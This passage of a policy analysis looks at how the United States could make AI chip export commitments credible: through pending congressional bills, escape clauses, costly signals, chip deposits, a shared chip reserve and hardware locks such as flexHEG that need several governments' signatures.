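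- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
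- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving partner governments 150 days to align their own controls.

By 5 December neither chamber had voted on the final package. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump may find it hard to refuse the package because he wants the military spending in the same bill. Trump vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that at least a couple of the measures had as much as a 65 per cent chance of passing. A year earlier, the White House and Nvidia had successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the final defence bill.

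The Chip Security Act has become less demanding on its way through Congress. The original text, in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave Commerce 180 days to require location checks. A House committee approved a later version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this version allows a year and lets Commerce choose among about four methods, including "periodic" audits. She objects that a company expecting an audit could move its chips beforehand. Smugglers may also deceive the inspectors who arrive. Avellar describes a 2026 indictment alleging that defendants filled a site with non-working replica servers carrying copied serial numbers.

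### Whom would the bills bind?

None of the three bills contains a promise to another country. The original Chip Security Act gives duties to the Commerce Secretary, who has to report to two congressional committees. Its suggestion that tracking could lead to "streamlined and larger shipments" for partners is only a statement of Congress's opinion. No foreign government would gain a right to any chips, or have legal grounds to complain if a later Congress repealed the Act.

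The OVERWATCH Act would also make the chip rules harder to loosen, while leaving the president free to tighten them. Loosening the ban on the best chips while it lasted would take a new law. To allow a sale of weaker chips, the president would have to notify Congress and wait. Congress could block the sale only by joint resolution, which the president can veto. Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that this procedure copies the one for arms sales, where members have introduced about 300 such resolutions without stopping a single sale.

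Informal pressure has been more effective. The State Department usually tells the relevant congressional committees about planned arms sales before sending the formal notice, and generally waits if a senior member objects. If the Commerce Department did the same, Chinese buyers would also have to worry about objections from senior committee members.

A law like this makes an American refusal more believable but makes concessions harder to offer. A president who wanted to trade Blackwell chips for inspections in China would need a vote in Congress. If Congress approved the trade, Beijing could trust the concession more than it could trust a licence.

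Khawam reports that the January version of the OVERWATCH Act would have cancelled every existing licence to sell H200-class chips to China, itself a policy reversal. Commerce could not have issued new licences until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a national AI strategy. The bill's technical thresholds would have stayed fixed for at least 24 months after Congress received the strategy. Any later change would have required agreement between agencies, consultation with Congress and a finding that it would not harm national security. That version would have banned Blackwell sales for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026), so bargaining has already shortened the ban by about six months.

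Allies would also benefit, but they would get no guarantee. The January text exempted trusted American cloud companies from some licensing requirements when they installed their own chips in countries outside the restricted group. That would help Microsoft build in Malaysia without giving Malaysia any commitment it could hold the US government to. The MATCH Act would pressure the Dutch and Japanese governments to follow American policy, whether or not they expected it to last.

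Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that partners need a stable American position. It calls it "the worst of both worlds" when the White House loosens controls while Congress tries to tighten them. Passing the bills would settle part of that dispute, at least for 18 months.

### The same promise in three forms

Suppose the United States promises a buyer state 100,000 advanced chips a year for five years, starting now. BIS could license each delivery under its ordinary rules. Congress could pass a statute requiring BIS to approve every delivery. Or the United States could deliver all 500,000 chips at once. Assume, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 25 per cent chance that BIS stops the licensed deliveries for good, and a 5 per cent chance that Congress repeals the statute. Assume also that each year's chips are 30 per cent more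 powerful than the previous year's.

| | Licence | Statute | Delivery in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all five batches arrive | 32 per cent | 81 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Average number of chips delivered | 305,000 | 452,000 | 500,000 |
| Average computing power, in today's chips | 476,000 | 797,000 | 500,000 |

Delivery in advance is the safest form, but it leaves the buyer with half a million chips of the oldest generation, which provide only slightly more computing power than the unreliable licence and much less than the statute. At these rates of progress, yearly batches are worth more on average than advance delivery whenever the annual chance of a stoppage is below 1 − 1/1.3, or about 23 per cent. A buyer that takes everything at once can use the chips sooner, but only if it has the buildings and electricity for them.

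The supplier gives up the least control with a license, more with a statute, and the most by delivering the chips. If the buyer started passing chips to China, BIS could stop a licensed delivery the same day. Congress might need months to change the statute, and nobody could recall chips that had already arrived.

Early delivery protects the buyer only if the supplier can't disable the chips remotely. The original Chip Security Act directed Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and allowed it to require such mechanisms later. A lawful buyer might reasonably fear that a future administration would use these mechanisms on its chips too, a danger that location tracking alone doesn't create.

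### A costly way out

A commitment that allows no exceptions may not survive its first emergency. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner studied this problem in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Governments that sign trade agreements can't foresee when an industry at home will demand protection. An escape clause lets them suspend their obligations temporarily without leaving the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner argue that using the clause has to be costly, because governments would otherwise use it constantly.

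Suppose a chip supplier would gain 1 by keeping the promised chips for itself in a normal year and 12 in an emergency, and each year has a one in ten chance of an emergency. If it breaks the promise, the agreement ends and the supplier loses future dealings worth 10. It will therefore keep the promise in normal years but break it in the first emergency, so the agreement has a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

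An escape clause could let the supplier skip one year's delivery if it pays the buyer 4. In a normal year, skipping isn't worth the price. In an emergency, the supplier gains 12 − 4 = 8 by using the clause and only 12 − 10 = 2 by breaking the promise, so it pays and resumes deliveries afterwards. Any price between 1 and 10 would work. If the price were lower, the supplier would skip every year, and if it were higher, the supplier would do better by breaking the promise. BIS already has the freedom such a clause would give it, but it owes foreign buyers nothing for using that freedom.

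Escape clauses are more dangerous in an agreement to limit AI training than in one to supply compute. A supplier can make up for a missed delivery later, but a state that suspends a training cap for a year keeps any model it trained during that year.

Some changes to a compute commitment are predictable enough to schedule. A cap on training compute has to fall as algorithms improve, and without an agreed procedure each cut would look like another change of policy. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a procedure that could serve as a model. Its members review the science at least every four years. If they can't reach a consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, without a new round of ratification.

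A compute agreement could similarly start with a cap of 10^24 FLOP and halve it every year in which developers learned to get the same results from half the compute. After two such years the cap would be 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and any government could check a proposed cut against the formula. Governments would still argue about how to measure progress in algorithms, so the agreement would need a default for when they can't agree. Keeping the old cap would be the more predictable default. Under the US suspension of the Affiliates Rule, by contrast, the restriction comes back if nobody acts.

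### Steps an unreliable state would avoid

States that distrust each other can begin with a smaller concession. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd defines a trustworthy state as one that would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Such a state can show that it is trustworthy by making a concession large enough that an untrustworthy state would refuse to make it, but small enough that a trustworthy state would risk having it exploited.

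Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the INF Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. He also withdrew from Afghanistan and announced large cuts to his army without asking for anything in return. Western leaders became much more willing to believe that Soviet aims had changed.

As with a reversal, how much an observer learns from a step depends on which other states would have taken it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state is trustworthy. If trustworthy states always complete a step and untrustworthy ones do so half the time, three completed steps raise that estimate to 89 per cent. If the steps demand so little that untrustworthy states complete each one 95 per cent of the time, the estimate rises only to 54 per cent.

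The suspensions that the United States and China have exchanged since 2025 commit each side to fairly little, since either can let them lapse within weeks. Repealing the Affiliates Rule outright would give China stronger evidence of US commitment, though BIS could still write a new one.

### When the temptation keeps growing

A state that expects AI to make it far more powerful has more trouble making credible commitments. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a large lead in AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that AI will necessarily give any state that much power, but a rival that fears this outcome might start a war to prevent it.

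A country that makes a promise today still needs others to trade and cooperate with it. With a large enough lead in AI, it might gain much more from breaking the promise and care much less about the consequences. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. In the condition *b* < *c* + *r*, the temptation *b* grows and the value of future dealings *r* may shrink. Suppose *c* is 9, *r* is 2, and *b* starts at 3 and doubles every year. After one year *b* is 6, and the country still does better by keeping the promise. After two years *b* is 12, which is more than *c* + *r* = 11, so the country does better by breaking it.

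The type shift problem is that a government's aims can change, either because new people take office or because power changes the people already there. A sincere gesture by one administration may therefore be weak evidence of the next one's aims. This problem is also the main worry about American chip policy.

Patell and Guest expect little from sunk costs, which a state incurs at the start regardless of what it does later. Even a state planning to abuse its lead would incur them to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival.

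Their more practical suggestions include appointing officials with a record of restraint, requiring consultation with Congress before a first strike, and limiting secrecy around weapons developed with AI. They think several such measures together might reassure a rival. But a new president could replace the officials, and the executive has found ways around war-powers law before, as in 2011, when it argued that American air strikes on Libya did not count as "hostilities".

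They see more promise in a deposit that a state loses if it breaks its promise. The United States could keep many AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If it broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Unlike a sum of money with a repayment date, the chips could stay there indefinitely, so the United States couldn't wait to get them back before attacking.

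It is hard to decide how large the deposit should be. A sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer, and such a country might also be strong enough to take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit over time. This is harder with chips because they lose value as better ones appear, so the United States would have to keep adding new ones just to maintain the deposit's value. The host would also have to be brave enough to act against the world's strongest military power.

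Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such an arrangement today. But a rival may not need complete reassurance. If it doubts that the United States will ever gain such an advantage, a modest increase in confidence could be enough to prevent a war. The promise might also only need to last until the rival caught up.

### A shared reserve

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough for one full load of a large reactor. It filled the reserve in 2019. A country can buy from it at the market price if its normal supply has failed, it can't find another seller, and it meets the agency's inspection requirements. The agency's director general applies criteria that member governments approved beforehand, so the supplier that cut off the fuel has no veto. Donors, including the United States,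 gave about $150 million for the reserve.

A chip reserve would cost more than the fuel bank and lose its value faster. At an assumed $30,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, twenty times as much. If new chips doubled in performance every two years, the reserve would match the performance of only 25,000 new chips after four years. Storing the chips in a warehouse would therefore be wasteful. A better design would be a working data centre that rented out its capacity in normal times and gave priority to members that had lost their supply.

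A reserve of American chips in another country would work only if Washington gave up some control, because American export law can follow the chips abroad. Washington would need to approve emergency use in advance, and the reserve would still depend on American designers for replacements. It could keep hospitals and ministries running while a government looked for alternatives, but it could not replace ten years of promised deliveries.

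### Chips that need several governments' signatures

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the commitment into the hardware. Its flexHEG design puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small "guarantee processor" that can read all the data and instructions entering or leaving the chip. The processor could certify that a training run stayed below a cap without revealing the model, and could refuse to run a forbidden job. If somebody tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and might permanently disable the chip.

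Either the chip's owner or several states together could control the rules. Suppose five governments hold signing keys and changing the rules requires four of them. Neither a new American president nor China's leaders could then raise the cap on these chips alone. The processor could also require a software update about every three months and stop the chip if none arrived. A government that left the agreement would keep its chips, but they would stop working when the last update expired unless the others agreed to renew it.

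The complete system is still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might need "several years" of development. Some AI chips already provide one part of the system, encryption of data while it is in use, but when the proposal appeared in April 2025, Nvidia's version did not yet work for jobs spread across several chips.

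Governments would also have to trust the people who made the devices. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for the device, which could lock if the processors' outputs differed. Inspectors would watch production and examine a random sample of finished devices in detail. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of 1,000 doctored devices.

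A state that can build new chips could still leave. A country with 10 million locked chips, whose suppliers could make 300,000 unlocked ones a month, would have 1.8 million unlocked chips six months after leaving, or 18 per cent of its former stock. That would be a serious disadvantage in a long race. But it would have its first 10,000 within about a day, and that many H100s could exceed a 10^24 FLOP cap in three days of training. The locks would therefore protect an agreement that limited the largest projects much better than one with a very low cap.

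The United States would also need TSMC's help, and China would have to rely on its weaker domestic industry. The locks would most constrain countries with no chip industry, which are the least able to start a race anyway. Those countries might object, because a buyer that now worries about losing future deliveries would also have to worry about a group of foreign governments stopping the chips it already owned. Petrie and colleagues suggest permanently allowing certain uses, which would partly answer this objection.

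### Locking in a mistake

The devices that are hardest to reverse also make mistakes harder to correct.

| Device | Who could reverse it | Cost of reversing it | Warning to others | Flexibility given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS licence or rule | BIS | Very little | Often none | Almost none |
| Treaty | In practice, the president | Reputation | Usually 6 to 12 months, if respected | Some |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president | Winning votes in both chambers | Usually weeks or months | Considerable |
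| Chips already delivered | Nobody, without seizing or disabling them | A serious dispute | Depends on the method | All control over those chips |
| Chips held abroad as a deposit | The state that owns them | The chips | None, unless agreed | Free use of the chips |
| Chips with shared signatures | Enough of the key holders, or one state by building new chips | For a state that leaves, most of its existing compute | Little before an open exit | Any change needs other states' consent |

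The 1998 satellite law shows the danger of fixing export rules in statute. It gave customers the stable rules that chip buyers lack, but it pushed some of them towards French manufacturers. By 2012 the State and Defense Departments had concluded that most commercial satellites could safely leave the weapons list, but they had to wait for Congress to change the law.

Chip thresholds could become outdated long before a ten-year law expires. Chatham House argues that developers increasingly improve AI through better algorithms, and cites the competitive models that the Chinese company DeepSeek has built despite limited access to chips. If that continues, a law based on processing performance might restrict ordinary business while missing the most dangerous models. Building a badly chosen rule into the chips themselves could be worse, because a single government with enough allies might be able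 to block its repeal.

An expiry date limits both the harm and the benefit of a commitment. The 18-month ban in the defence bill would end before a bad threshold had been in force for long, but also long before a buyer had finished a ten-year investment.

Governments could avoid part of this trade-off by fixing what they owe each other while leaving the technical rules open to change. A supply agreement might guarantee compensation for every missed delivery without fixing the threshold at which a chip needs a licence. BIS could then stop shipments as soon as it found them dangerous, and the buyer could spend the compensation on another supplier if one were available.
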